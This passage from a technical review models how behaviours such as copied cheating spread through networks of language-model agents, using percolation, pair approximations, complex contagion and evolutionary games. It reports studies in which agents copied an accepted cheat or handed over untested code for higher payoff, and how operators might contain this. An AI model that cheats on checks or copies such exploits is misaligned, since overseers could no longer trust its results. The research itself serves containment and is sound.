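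*Clustering in complex networks. II. Percolation properties* reports that weak clustering hinders the formation of a large connected island but strong clustering favours it. The change occurs at a clustering coefficient of 1/(k − 1), which is 0.2 for six neighbours. The equal-degree networks in the table have coefficients well above that value, yet their thresholds keep rising. The reversal probably depends on unequal degrees, with strong clustering packing well-connected agents into a dense core where a behaviour can persist even though it fails elsewhere. Many agent systems have unequal degrees because coordinators have more contacts than workers, so inferring resistance from a high clustering coefficient without also looking at the hubs would be unwise.

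### Immune agents and blocked bridges

A behaviour can also stall because some agents never adopt it. Suppose transmission is certain but a share of agents, placed at random, is immune. In a random regular network of degree six, a new adopter has five other neighbours, and the behaviour keeps spreading only if, on average, at least one of them can adopt it. Stopping it therefore requires at least 80% of agents to be immune, compared with 50% on the triangular lattice.

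If transmission is uncertain, fewer immune agents are needed. In the random network, the behaviour can spread when

s × (share of agents that can adopt) × (k − 1) > 1,

so at s = 0.5 it takes 60% immunity to stop it. An operator could approach such a share by mixing in agents that run a resistant model, such as the Claude Opus 5.5 agents that never copied a cheat in Vaid's tests. The calculation assumes that the operator scatters them. If all the resistant agents work in one team, the others remain as well connected to one another as before.

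Where immune agents sit in a network can matter more than how many there are. *Bias Cascade* (2026) includes a small test with 16 language-model agents standing in for people, each with four contacts. Two agents adopted at the start, and the others learned of the matter when a contact adopted. In the clustered network, the number of new adopters was 4 after the first round and stayed at 4. In the random network, it was 3 after the first round and 7 from the second round on.

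Agents in the clustered network were no harder to convince. Of the 8 that received a notification, 4 adopted, compared with 7 of 14 in the other network. But the early adopters in the clustered network were all in one area, and none of the four agents connecting that area to the rest adopted, so six agents never received a notification. This is the clearest example of a stall among language-model agents, but it comes from a single random seed. If each connecting agent had an even chance of adopting, independently of the others, all four would decline in about one run in 16, so chance may explain much of the result. The test was designed to check the opposite prediction, that clustering increases adoption. That prediction holds for behaviours that need several sources, and Banerjee and Moghaddas found such an advantage among agents that adopted only with reinforcement.

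### Counting pairs

Percolation describes agents that transmit for a while and then stop for good. But many agents can relapse. For example, an agent that an operator has reset may read the same bad example in a neighbour's files and adopt the behaviour again. This kind of recovery has no equally simple shortcut, and researchers usually model it with the pair approximation.

This model counts links as well as adopters. A stands for an adopter and N for a non-adopter. Square brackets give the number in the network, so [A] is the number of adopters and [NA] is the number of links between a non-adopter and an adopter. [AA] counts each link between two adopters twice, once from each end. As before, τ is the rate at which an adopter converts a given neighbour, and g is the recovery rate.

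New adopters can appear only where a non-adopter has a link to an adopter, so

d[A]/dt = τ[NA] − g[A].

This equation is exact for average numbers, but it requires [NA], which changes as well:

d[NA]/dt = τ[NNA] − τ[ANA] − τ[NA] − g[NA] + g[AA].

Each term is one way of gaining or losing such a link:

- τ[NNA] covers chains of two non-adopters and an adopter. When the adopter converts the middle agent, the link between the two non-adopters becomes a new N–A link.
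- τ[ANA] covers non-adopters that sit between two adopters. When one adopter converts the middle agent, its link to the other adopter is no longer an N–A link.
- τ[NA] covers links that disappear because the adopter on the link converts its partner.
- g[NA] covers links that disappear because the adopter recovers.
- g[AA] covers links between two adopters that become N–A links because one of them recovers.

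If every agent has k neighbours, then [AA] = k[A] − [NA], so pairs need no further equation, but triples do. An equation for triples would contain groups of four, an equation for those would contain groups of five, and so on until the model described the whole network. Pair-based models avoid this by estimating triples from pairs, a step known as a closure.

The standard closure starts from an N–A link and looks at the non-adopter's other k − 1 neighbours. It assumes that they are adopters as often as the neighbours of non-adopters are in general, regardless of the adopter already on the link. If h is the share of non-adopters' links that lead to other non-adopters, this gives

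[NNA] ≈ (k − 1) h [NA] and [ANA] ≈ (k − 1)(1 − h)[NA].

When adopters are rare, h is close to 1. At the threshold, the number of adopters and the number of N–A links both hold steady. Let a be the number of non-adopting neighbours per adopter, [NA]/[A]. The first equation then requires g = τa. Substituting this into the second and dividing by τa leaves

(k − 1) − 1 − a + (k − a) = 0,

so a = k − 1. Each adopter has on average one neighbour that is already an adopter, and the behaviour spreads only if

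τ/g > 1/(k − 1).

Dangerfield and colleagues give the same threshold, which is 0.20 for six neighbours, compared with 0.167 in the mean-field model. Above this threshold, the long-run share of adopters is x/(1 + x), where x = k(τ/g − 1/(k − 1)).

| τ/g, with six neighbours | Final share, mean-field | Final share, pair approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 17% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 23% |
| 0.30 | 44% | 38% |
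| 0.50 | 67% | 64% |
| 1.00 | 83% | 83% |

The correction is large near the threshold and negligible for a behaviour that spreads easily. At τ/g = 1, most agents have adopted the behaviour, so which ones are neighbours hardly matters.

Barnard, Berthouze and colleagues (2019) show in *Epidemic threshold in pairwise models for clustered networks* that the pair threshold rises to 1/(k − 2), or 0.25, if adopters recover permanently. It rises because converts can no longer reconvert the source that converted them. This threshold agrees with percolation. An adopter converts a given neighbour before recovering with probability τ/(τ + g), which equals 0.20 when τ/g = 0.25, and 0.20 is the bond threshold for the random network.

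### Adding triangles to the pair model

The standard closure does not depend on clustering, so, like the eigenvalue, it gives the same threshold for clustered and unclustered networks of equal degree. It leaves out the fact that when a triple forms a triangle, its two outer agents are also neighbours, so one may already have converted the other.

Keeling (1999), in *The effects of local spatial structure on epidemiological invasions*, studied the correlations that build up between neighbours early in an outbreak. Barnard and colleagues set out the closure that came from this work. For a third agent in state X, which can be A or N, it reads

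[XNA] ≈ (k − 1) × [NA] × hₓ × (1 − C + C ρₓ).

The first three factors repeat the standard closure. [NA] is the number of links to start from, k − 1 is the number of other neighbours the non-adopter has, and hₓ is the share of non-adopters' links that lead to agents in state X. The bracket is the new part. C is the clustering coefficient, so a share 1 − C of triples have outer agents that are not linked, and these need no correction. In the remaining share C, the outer agents are linked, and the estimate is multiplied by

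ρₓ = M[XA] / (k[X][A]),

where M is the total number of agents. This ratio compares the actual number of links between agents in state X and adopters with the number to be expected if adopters were scattered at random. Because adopters collect next to adopters, the ratio is above 1 when X is an adopter and below 1 when X is a non-adopter.

At an early stage when the average adopter has four non-adopting and two adopting neighbours, the ratio for non-adopters is 4/6, or 0.67. With C = 0.4, the bracket equals 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.67, or 0.87, so converting an agent creates about 4.3 new N–A links instead of 5. The closure also includes some non-adopters with two adopting neighbours at this stage, whereas the standard closure includes practically none. With six neighbours per agent and recovery with relapse, the two effects together raise the threshold from 0.20 to about 0.22.

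The closure can give chances that don't add up to 1, even though the third agent in a closed triple must be either an adopter or a non-adopter. In the example the chances are 0.67 and 0.22, which leaves out 11% of these neighbours. An improved closure, which Barnard and colleagues also analyse, divides each chance by their sum, giving 0.75 and 0.25. Here the threshold barely changes, staying at about 0.22. But Barnard and colleagues found that the formula for the threshold depends on which closure is used, and we can't tell from the model alone which closure is more accurate.

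They also found that, with the Keeling closure and permanent recovery, a behaviour dies out at any transmission rate if C exceeds (k − 2)/(k − 1). For six neighbours, the limit is 0.8. Some limit makes sense, because a coefficient of 1 would mean separate groups of seven with no links between them. The exact figure is less reliable, because it comes from an approximation applied where its assumptions hold least well.

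### Where pair models fail

The Keeling closure describes a network with two numbers, k and C, so it gives the same answer for the triangular lattice and the network of overlapping groups of four, which share both numbers. With permanent recovery, Barnard and colleagues' equations put the threshold at τ/g = 0.37, or s = 0.27. This is too low for the lattice, where the threshold is at least s = 0.35, and too high for the groups of four, where it is only about 0.24 if links work independently.

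On the lattice, the closure misses longer loops. Two branches of spread that split at one agent soon meet again, four, five or six links later, and each meeting wastes exposures that counting triangles does not capture. The error is largest near the threshold, because a behaviour that barely survives spreads through long chains of adoption, which give these loops many chances to interfere. Far above the threshold, nearly every agent adopts and the error shrinks. This is a problem for operators, because a containment measure that is only just strong enough puts the system near the threshold, where the model is least reliable.

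One remedy is to track more than pairs. Approximate master equations sort agents by their own state and by how many of their neighbours have adopted the behaviour. An agent with six neighbours falls into one of 14 categories, from a non-adopter with no adopting neighbours to an adopter with six. These equations capture the variety of neighbourhoods better than a pair model does, but they still leave out links among the neighbours.

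Cui, KhudaBukhsh and Koeppl (2022), in *Motif-based mean-field approximation of interacting particles on clustered networks*, add those links. A motif is a small pattern such as a single link, a triangle or a square. Their equations group agents by the motifs they belong to and by the state of every other agent in each motif. The approximate master equations are the special case in which every motif is a single link. The transmission rate can also depend on the pattern, for instance if two adopters linked to each other have more influence than two that are not. Cui and colleagues compared the equations with simulations of 10,000 nodes on networks built from links and triangles. For spread with recovery, the motif equations matched the simulations more closely than degree-based, pair-based and master-equation models. The older methods were least accurate near the critical point of a different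 process, a model of magnetism in which each node tends to align with its neighbours.

This was a favourable test, because the simulated networks were built from the same motifs that the equations assume. The number of categories also grows quickly as motifs get larger, and someone has to work out which motifs a real network contains. *Random graphs with arbitrary clustering and their applications* (2020) extends the percolation approach to random networks built from mixtures of larger groups and calculates the size of the largest island. Both methods join their motifs at random, so neither would reproduce the long loops of a lattice.

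*Pair Approximation Meets Reality* (2025) put a pair model to a harder test by comparing it with simulations on networks recorded in real workplaces. Both used a rule under which people either follow a group of neighbours or decide independently. How well the model matched the simulations varied between networks. The fit was expected to be poorest in the smallest network, which had 165 people, but it was poorest in another one. In one large network, simulated adoption had no clear threshold.

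Simulation avoids the closure problem because it can use the actual map of links, including hubs, one-way channels and long loops. *Networks and the Epidemiology of Infectious Disease* describes closures as the only versatile way to calculate the course of an outbreak on a general network without full simulation. That is a strong argument for using them on a national population, but a weaker one for a few hundred or a few thousand agents whose connections the operator has recorded, because a laptop can simulate a simple adoption rule on such a network thousands of times. The pair equations are still useful for explaining results and showing which quantities to measure, but simulating a particular agent network makes more sense for deciding whether it is above or below its threshold.

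## Adoption that needs several sources

Clustering slows a simple contagion because several adopters expose the same few agents instead of reaching new ones. When an agent adopts a behaviour only after several neighbours have, clustering can help the behaviour spread by providing those repeated exposures.

### A threshold of two

Suppose every agent has six neighbours and adopts as soon as two of them have adopted. Two linked agents start as adopters. On the triangular lattice, any two linked agents share two neighbours, one on each side of the link. Those two neighbours adopt in the first round, forming a diamond of four adopters. Each side of the diamond is another linked pair with a shared neighbour just outside it, so four more agents adopt in the second round. The total grows from 2 to 4, then 8, then 14, and the behaviour eventually fills the lattice.

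In a large random regular network of the same degree, the two starters usually have no neighbours in common. Among 256 agents, a linked pair shares a neighbour only about 8% of the time. Without a shared neighbour, each of the starters' ten other neighbours sees only one adopter, so none adopts and the spread stops.

The behaviour fails to spread through the random network only because so few agents start with it. If 12% of agents, chosen at random, start with the behaviour, about 16% of the others already have two or more adopting neighbours in either network. The behaviour then spreads through a large random network too.

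Damon Centola and Michael Macy developed the theory in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007). Banerjee and Moghaddas credit them with distinguishing simple from complex contagion. The "long ties" in the title are links between distant parts of a network. A simple contagion spreads quickly across them, but the agent at the far end sees only one adopter, which isn't enough if it needs to see two before adopting. In 2010, Centola tested the idea on people in an online social network and found that a socially reinforced behaviour spread further on clustered networks than on random ones.

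### Reach against reinforcement

Most agents don't follow a strict threshold. They sometimes adopt after one exposure and sometimes refuse after many. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, allow for this with two probabilities. An exposure leads to adoption with probability p₁ until the agent has met a set number of different adopters. After that, the probability is p₂, which is at least as high. Adopters influence their neighbours for T rounds and then stop. The behaviour is a simple contagion if p₁ and p₂ are equal, and it follows a strict threshold if p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 1.

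They ran this model on ring lattices and on random networks of the same degree, and found four kinds of outcome:

- The behaviour spreads further on the clustered network.
- It spreads further on the random network.
- It reaches everyone on both, but sooner on the random network.
- It hardly spreads on either.

Even under the conditions that favoured clustering most, clustered networks came out ahead by a 5% margin in only 22% of the combinations of p₁ and p₂. That percentage counts every combination equally, but real behaviours may be concentrated in one part of the range, so it doesn't measure how often clustering helps them.

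What decides the outcome is whether the extra adoption from reinforcement makes up for the agents that clustered links fail to reach. The two linked starters show how this works. They have ten outward links in both networks. In the random network the links lead to ten agents, and on the lattice they lead to eight, two of which are exposed twice. With a threshold of two, a second exposure to the same agent produces a new adopter with probability (1 − p₁)p₂, because the first exposure must have failed. Using that link to reach a new agent instead would succeed with probability p₁. After one round, the lattice is therefore ahead on average if

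(1 − p₁)p₂ > p₁.

This condition is easy to satisfy, but the lattice's early lead may not last. With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.9, the lattice gains 3.7 adopters on average in the first round and the random network gains 3.0. Each new adopter in the random network then converts an average of 1.5 others without reinforcement, while the patch on the lattice can grow only at its edge. In a large population, the random network therefore overtakes the lattice.

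Clustering usually has a lasting advantage only when p₁ is too low for the behaviour to sustain itself on random links. This happens when the behaviour's chance of spreading along each link over all T rounds is below 1/(k − 1), the threshold for simple contagion.

| Rounds of influence, T | Lowest p₁ for spread without reinforcement, 6 neighbours | Same, 12 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9% |
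| 3 | 7% | 3% |
| 10 | 2% | 1% |

The table helps explain why Wan and colleagues found that clustering had less of an advantage when influence lasted longer or agents had more neighbours. Under those conditions, clustering tended to help only when p₁ was close to 0 and p₂ was close to 1. The need for a high p₂ makes sense because, when single exposures lead to almost no adoption, the edge of a patch advances only if agents with enough adopting neighbours adopt too.

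Requiring more sources also weakens the advantage. On a ring lattice with six neighbours per agent, three adjacent adopters reach six others. Four of the six have at least two adopters as neighbours, but only two have all three. In a random network, three linked adopters would reach 14 agents.

For AI agents, the time of influence, T, may matter most. It can be long, because a file in a shared folder can remain visible for a whole project. Clustering would then help a behaviour spread only if agents almost never adopted it from a single source. Copied cheating does not come close to meeting that condition, since most of Vaid's gpt-4.1 agents adopted a cheat after seeing one accepted example.

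### Two studies that disagree

Banerjee and Moghaddas argue that their agents meet the condition, since almost none accepted the claim without reinforcement and almost all accepted it with enough. They tested this with the claim that it would be 36°C in Boston the next day, a temperature between those that agents readily believed and those they mostly rejected. Over 100 runs per network, an average of 67% of agents ended up believing the claim on the ring lattice (clustering coefficient 0.60) and 43% on the nearly random network (0.20). The shares were 83% and 65% with a second model, and 62% and 48% with a claim about commuting times.

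The average difference is clear, but individual runs overlapped a lot. In the main test, a run on the ring lattice beat a run on the random network in about two thirds of pairings, counting ties as half. The researchers also found that, near the point where a claim stops spreading, identical conditions could produce either a large cascade or a small one. The averages may therefore mostly reflect how often a large cascade occurred.

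The network task in *Bias Cascade* was based on Centola's experiment, but the run described earlier produced the opposite result. Adoption stalled at four new agents in the clustered network and reached seven in the random one. That run was one of five with different random seeds. Clustering increased adoption in one of the five, made no difference in one and reduced it in three. On average across all five, it reduced adoption by two agents out of 14. The same task with eight models and five seeds each gives 40 comparisons. Clustering increased adoption in 10 of them, reduced it in 16 and made no difference in 14. A split of 16 to 10 could easily be chance, so the results suggest that clustering did not reliably increase adoption, and there is little evidence that it reduced adoption.

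| | Agents judging a claim | Agents simulating people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 30 | 16 |
| Neighbours per agent | 6 on average | 4 |
| Initial adopters | 12% | 2 of 16 |
| What each agent knows | How many of ten peers accept the claim | Its own profile and memory, and what its contacts do |
| Rounds | 15 | 4 |
| Adoption with clustering | Higher on average | Higher in 10 of 40 comparisons, lower in 16 |

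Both studies used live models, but in different ways. Banerjee and Moghaddas converted the share of an agent's neighbours that believed the claim into a number out of ten and put only that number in the prompt. All agents with the same number of believing neighbours shared one call to the model, and a random draw determined each agent's decision. In effect, the simulation applied a response curve that the researchers had already measured. The experiment is therefore a good test of how belief spreads through a network under that curve, but weaker evidence about agents that read one another's reasoning.

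In *Bias Cascade*, each agent had its own personality, age and education, taken from survey records, and kept a memory between rounds. Extra exposure doesn't seem to have made these agents more willing to adopt, since notified agents adopted at the same rate in both networks in the run that stalled. If the response curve is roughly flat, p₁ and p₂ are nearly equal and the behaviour is a simple contagion, which spreads better through random links. This has to be inferred, and from only one run, because the paper gives a single adoption rate for all notified agents, whether they had one adopting contact or several.

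A control experiment supports the idea that the agents' responses were responsible. When the researchers replaced the models with simple programmed rules in the same environments, the results, averaged over five seeds, matched the direction found in humans in all 30 of the benchmark's tasks, including this one. Clustering could therefore help in that environment if agents responded to reinforcement. However, the model that wrote the rules had full information about how the environments worked, which made a match easier to achieve.

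Refusals were also less permanent in the claim experiment, where agents had no memory and those that declined could still adopt in a later round. An agent with a 10% chance of adopting per round has a 79% chance of adopting within 15 rounds, so a refusal at a bridge between groups would rarely last. The agents in the other study had only four rounds and could stick to their decisions, and in the stalled run the refusals at the bridges lasted to the end. Such refusals are more likely to stop the spread in clustered networks because fewer routes lead out of each group.

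Researchers could test the two explanations separately. To measure the response curve, they could hold the network fixed and vary how many of an agent's contacts have adopted the behaviour. They could then compare runs where agents can reconsider with runs where they can't. Until someone does this, the response curve is a plausible but not yet established explanation of the clash.

### Forecasting a network from single agents

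If the response curve determines whether clustering helps, an operator might be able to predict how a behaviour will spread by measuring the curve on single agents before connecting them. The curve is easy to measure, because a researcher can give the same model the same prompt hundreds of times.

The most detailed test is in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026). Each agent ran a small open model, Mistral 7B, and decided whether to share one of four political posts, knowing only that m of the k accounts it followed had shared it. The researchers requested 200 decisions for every combination of m and k, using 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries per post.

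The agents had no fixed threshold for sharing a post, either in the number of contacts who had shared it or in the proportion. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post, agents shared the one supporting gun ownership 82% of the time and each of the others at most 23% of the time. The same model could therefore respond to one post almost as in a simple contagion and to another as in a complex one.

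This is a problem for the claim experiment, which described every neighbourhood as a number of believers out of ten. It presented one believer among six neighbours as roughly two among ten, and Baumann and Starnini's agents would probably have treated those differently.

To turn single decisions into a forecast, Baumann and Starnini accounted for agents deciding again whenever another contact shared. If f(m, k) is the probability of sharing at one such decision, the probability of having shared by the time m contacts have done so is

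F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k))(1 − f(2, k)) … (1 − f(m, k)).

For example, if f is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the first three contacts, F is about 0.75 after the third. Repeated contacts can make adoption likely even when the probability at each one is modest.

They compared the forecasts with live simulations of 1,000 agents on two kinds of random network and on a network with hubs. The full set of curves closely predicted the final share of sharers and the number of starters needed for a large cascade, although one post and, to a lesser extent, another spread slightly earlier than predicted. A single curve that averaged over all values of k was much less accurate. On the network with hubs, its error in the final share averaged between 17 and 38 percentage points, depending on the post. It usually predicted too much spread, but on the sparsest network it failed to predict a large cascade of the gun-ownership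 post.

Some of that error arises because the single curve is an average that gave each value of k equal weight. On the network with hubs, the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts therefore supplied 94% of the curve. Weighting by the number of agents at each degree, or by how often a cascade reached them, still left an error of at least 2.9 points for every post and network. There is also no general correction, because posts with equally strong dependence on k produced errors that differed by about a factor of two on the same network.

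The success of the full curves is less impressive than it looks, as the paper acknowledges. The agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, so measuring them at every m and k describes them completely. The networks also contained few triangles. The equations used for the forecasts assume a network without short loops, so they would be less accurate on a clustered network. Simulating the measured curve should work equally well there, since these agents respond only to counts.

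Forecasts are harder for agents that discuss a question. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) reanalysed 9,455 published runs in which 32 agents updated their opinions over eight rounds. Itkin fitted simple statistical models to the agents' decisions, then used each model to simulate a whole discussion from the starting opinions. Including neighbours' opinions improved predictions of an agent's next opinion in all 16 combinations of language model, question type and test. The improvement in group forecasts was smaller and less reliable. On new questions, including neighbours' opinions reduced the average error in the group's mean opinion by 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the networks were also new, the reduction was 0.02 and could have been zero, though it became clearer after Itkin added information about the questions and the agents'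 personas.

The remaining errors were much larger than these gains. For Qwen on factual questions, the error was about 0.49, which amounts to misjudging the share of agents in agreement by 25 percentage points. For Llama on opinion questions, tested on new questions and new networks, including neighbours' opinions improved the individual predictions but raised the group error from 0.42 to 0.53. A model that ignored interaction had an error of only 0.17. Itkin chose the Llama case after seeing the results because it showed such a clear reversal, so it isn't typical. Group forecasts improved in 14 of the 16 combinations.

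A model can predict individuals better and the group worse because a group forecast uses the model's own earlier predictions as input. A small bias in the first round changes what every simulated agent sees in the second, and the errors can build up over later rounds. Individual accuracy measured on recorded discussions doesn't reveal this build-up, since every prediction starts from what the real agents did.

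Adding past opinions also improved individual predictions in 15 of 16 combinations, again without clearly improving predictions for the group. In later experiments, past opinions seemed to help forecasts for one model and hurt them for another, but a test on 24 new statements did not confirm this difference for forecasts made from the starting opinions. Past opinions did improve forecasts for Qwen that began after three observed rounds, but a simpler two-state model fitted to those rounds still beat the adjusted network model.

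Itkin also ran new discussions on rings where each agent had four neighbours, which gives a clustering coefficient of 0.5. Over three rounds, with 16 to 128 agents, neighbours' opinions did not clearly improve group forecasts for either of the two models tested most fully. This is weak evidence that neighbours don't matter, because in 9 of the 23 pairs of model and question available for fitting, every agent gave the same answer throughout the training data, so there was no variation to explain. The experiment also had no random network for comparison.

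Replacing all the agents with copies of one average agent takes less computation. Itkin (2026) argues in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* that the accuracy of this approach depends on what agents can see. If everyone reacts to the same public number, individual variation averages out and the error shrinks with the square root of the population, so a hundred times as many agents give a tenth of the error. If agents in the same community share a misleading signal, adding agents to each community doesn't remove the error. If agents see only their neighbours, the average can hide the differences that drive their behaviour.

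Complex contagion makes this last problem worse. Suppose agents adopt when at least half their neighbours have adopted. In half the population, 80% of each agent's neighbours have adopted, and in the other half none have. An agent with the average share of adopting neighbours, 40%, would not adopt, but half the actual agents would. Clustering produces this unevenness because adopters gather in patches.

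Itkin tested part of the theory on decisions that the model DeepSeek made for households in a simulated economy. Spending decisions responded almost linearly to an economic signal, and all five of his predictions about the error held. Decisions about whether to work levelled off at high values of the signal, and two of the five predictions failed. Even when each agent misread the signal independently, the error stayed near 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200, although the theory predicted that it would keep shrinking. He later calculated that the bend in the response would produce an error of exactly this size. The match is convincing, but he looked for the explanation after the prediction had failed.

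Itkin proposes using a pair approximation instead of a model of the average agent when agents see only their neighbours. His test on new networks supported the predicted differences between public, community and neighbour-only signals, but it used simulated contagion without language models. It is therefore unclear how well a pair approximation would forecast complex contagion among live agents, especially in clustered networks, where pair models already have trouble with simple contagion.

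## Copying the strategies that pay

In the models described so far, an agent's chance of adopting a behaviour depends on how many adopters it has seen. Adoption can also depend on how well those adopters are doing. An agent may copy whichever approach passed the most tests, and a user may switch to the model and instructions that worked for a colleague. A harmful behaviour can then spread because its adopters do better than others, even if everyone is worse off once it is common.

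### The replicator equation and pairwise copying

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when agents imitate success, describes this process with the replicator equation. Let xᵢ be the share of agents using strategy i, fᵢ the average payoff of those agents and φ the average payoff of the whole population. In the form that *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives,

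dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ).

In the replicator equation, a strategy becomes more common as long as its payoff is above the population average. The equation assumes a very large, well-mixed population in which no agent tries strategies at random.

Simulations also need a rule for single agents. Under pairwise copying, an agent compares its own payoff P₁ with the payoff P₂ of one other agent, and copies that agent's strategy with probability

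1 / (1 + exp(−s(P₂ − P₁))).

Here s is the strength of selection. At s = 0 the agent ignores payoffs and flips a coin, and at high values it almost always copies the higher earner.

Suppose agents exchange code in pairs. A cooperator tests its code before handing it over, which costs it c and saves its partner b (a benefit here, not the conversion rate of the mean-field models). An exploiter hands over untested code. If x is the share of exploiters and everyone meets everyone, an exploiter earns b(1 − x) on average and a cooperator earns b(1 − x) − c. The exploiter is always ahead by c, so the replicator equation becomes

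dx/dt = c x(1 − x).

This is the logistic curve of simple contagion without recovery. With b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoff falls from 2 to 0 as exploiters replace cooperators. A larger b would not prevent this, because exploiters receive the benefit too.

Pairwise copying leads to the same outcome. At s = 1, a cooperator that compares itself with an exploiter switches 73% of the time, and an exploiter that compares itself with a cooperator switches 27% of the time. If every agent makes one comparison per round, exploiters grow from 1% of the population to half in about ten rounds and to 99% in about 20. Any payoff advantage is enough for exploiters to spread on average, but at s = 1 a lone exploiter in a large population still disappears by chance 37% of the time.

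An operator can reverse the spread by changing the payoffs. If checks catch untested code a quarter of the time, and each catch lowers the exploiter's payoff by 5, the expected penalty is 1.25. Cooperators then have the higher payoff, so cooperation spreads as agents copy the more successful strategy.

### The game on a network

Now suppose that agents exchange code only with their k neighbours and copy only from them. A cooperator with i cooperating neighbours earns bi − ck, and an exploiter with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that selection can favour cooperation in this setting if

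b/c > k.

Cooperation is "favoured" here if a single cooperator among exploiters has a better than 1/N chance of taking over the population, where N is the number of agents. A cooperator would have exactly a 1/N chance if payoffs made no difference. With 500 agents, that threshold is 0.2%, so a favoured strategy can still fail nearly every time.

The rule holds for death-birth updating, in which one randomly chosen agent at a time drops its strategy and copies a neighbour's. The chance of copying each neighbour is proportional to that neighbour's fitness. Ohtsuki and colleagues also assumed weak selection, meaning that the game has only a small effect on fitness.

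Their derivation uses the pair approximation. Let r be the difference between the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates and the chance that an exploiter's neighbour does. An agent that has just copied a neighbour is certain to match it. Its other k − 1 neighbours are two links away from the agent it copied, and if the network has no loops, the resemblance across two links is r². Resemblance between neighbours stays steady when

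kr = 1 + (k − 1)r²,

which gives r = 1/(k − 1), apart from the case r = 1, where all agents already use one strategy.

A cooperator and an exploiter that both neighbour the updating agent each have k − 1 other neighbours. Among these, the cooperator has (k − 1)r = 1 more cooperator than the exploiter does. That extra cooperator adds b to its score, while cooperating with its own k neighbours subtracts ck. The cooperator therefore scores higher if b is greater than ck. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours testing code on a ring where every agent has two neighbours, but not in a network where each has three or more.

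Pairwise copying removes this advantage. The two agents being compared are neighbours, so the exploiter receives help from the cooperator. This makes up for having, on average, one fewer cooperator among its other neighbours. Both agents therefore receive the same help on average, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by ck however large b is. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) show in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* that pairwise copying behaves like birth-death updating, in which a successful agent passes its strategy to a random neighbour.

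| Updating rule | Selection favours cooperation if | With six neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth: the agent takes a neighbour's strategy, weighing all neighbours by fitness | b/c > k | b/c > 6 |
| Imitation: the same, but the agent can also keep its own strategy | b/c > k + 2 | b/c > 8 |
| Birth-death: a successful agent's strategy replaces a random neighbour's | Never | Never |
| Pairwise copying: the agent compares itself with one neighbour | Never | Never |

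Which rule fits AI agents depends on how they, or the people running them, decide what to copy. An operator who resets an agent and chooses its new instructions based on all its neighbours' scores is close to death-birth updating. A user who asks one colleague what they use and how well it works is copying pairwise. The same network could protect cooperation under death-birth updating but not under pairwise copying.

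### What clustering adds

The derivation ignores loops, so it could be wrong for clustered networks. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) calls the original argument "clever, but nonrigorous". But Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations, which included lattices, agreed well with the rule. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* judges the agreement sufficiently good even though the derivation leaves out loops.

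An exact result explains why. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, proved that under death-birth updating and weak selection, a network of N agents with k equally strong links each favours cooperation if

(N/k − 2)b > (N − 2)c.

The required b/c does not depend on the clustering coefficient. Triangles place cooperators next to more cooperators, but they also make an agent's competitors its neighbours, and the two effects cancel. Vaid's triangular lattice and its reshuffled counterpart, with 256 agents and six neighbours each, would both need b/c above 6.25. Population size matters more, since the requirement rises to 9.3 with 30 agents, and no benefit is large enough with 12 or fewer.

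How agents divide their time among neighbours also matters. Allen and colleagues replace k with an effective number of neighbours, which is one divided by the chance that an agent picks the same neighbour twice in two random picks weighted by time spent. If every agent spends half its time with one neighbour and a tenth with each of five others, that chance is 0.30 and the effective number is 3.3. In a large population, cooperation then needs a benefit of little more than three times the cost, even though every agent has six neighbours.

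Clustering may still matter outside these assumptions. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, studied games with more than two players. Their approximation matched simulations on random regular networks and simple rings but differed systematically from them on other networks. The first two types have few or no triangles, so clustering is a plausible cause of the mismatch.

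Networks with unequal degrees are another exception. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated developers who either always or never follow safety precautions. Unsafe developers work faster but risk losing everything in a disaster, and all developers copy pairwise. Square lattices gave nearly the same results as a well-mixed population, whether each developer had four neighbours (clustering coefficient zero) or eight (0.43). On networks with hubs, unsafe behaviour was less common under most conditions, and the reduction was larger when these networks had many triangles.

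That extra reduction is the best evidence here that clustering can hold back a harmful strategy, but the reduction depends on how payoffs are calculated. Each developer's payoff was the sum over all its races, so hubs could earn far more than others and attract imitators. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided payoffs by the number of neighbours, the results looked much like those without hubs. In long races, hubs also sometimes increased unsafe behaviour where safety would have been better for everyone.

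### Hundreds of users copying one another's settings

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, applied pairwise copying to strategies that language models had written. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy for a game, either with a Collective attitude (altruistic or prosocial, for example) or with a Selfish one. The same model then turned its description into code. Each model produced 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games:

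- In the public goods game, the software doubles all contributions and shares them equally, including with players who gave nothing.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows more slowly, or not at all, if they take too much.

A simulation then gave 512 users a model and an attitude each. In every generation, it sorted users at random into groups of 4 or 64 to play 20-round games. Each user then compared its payoff with that of one random peer and could copy the peer's model and attitude, though not its code. After 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, the populations looked like this:

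| Game | Group size | Most common combination | Users with a Collective attitude | Welfare (0% worst possible, 100% best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Gemini, Selfish (27%) | 40% | 65% |
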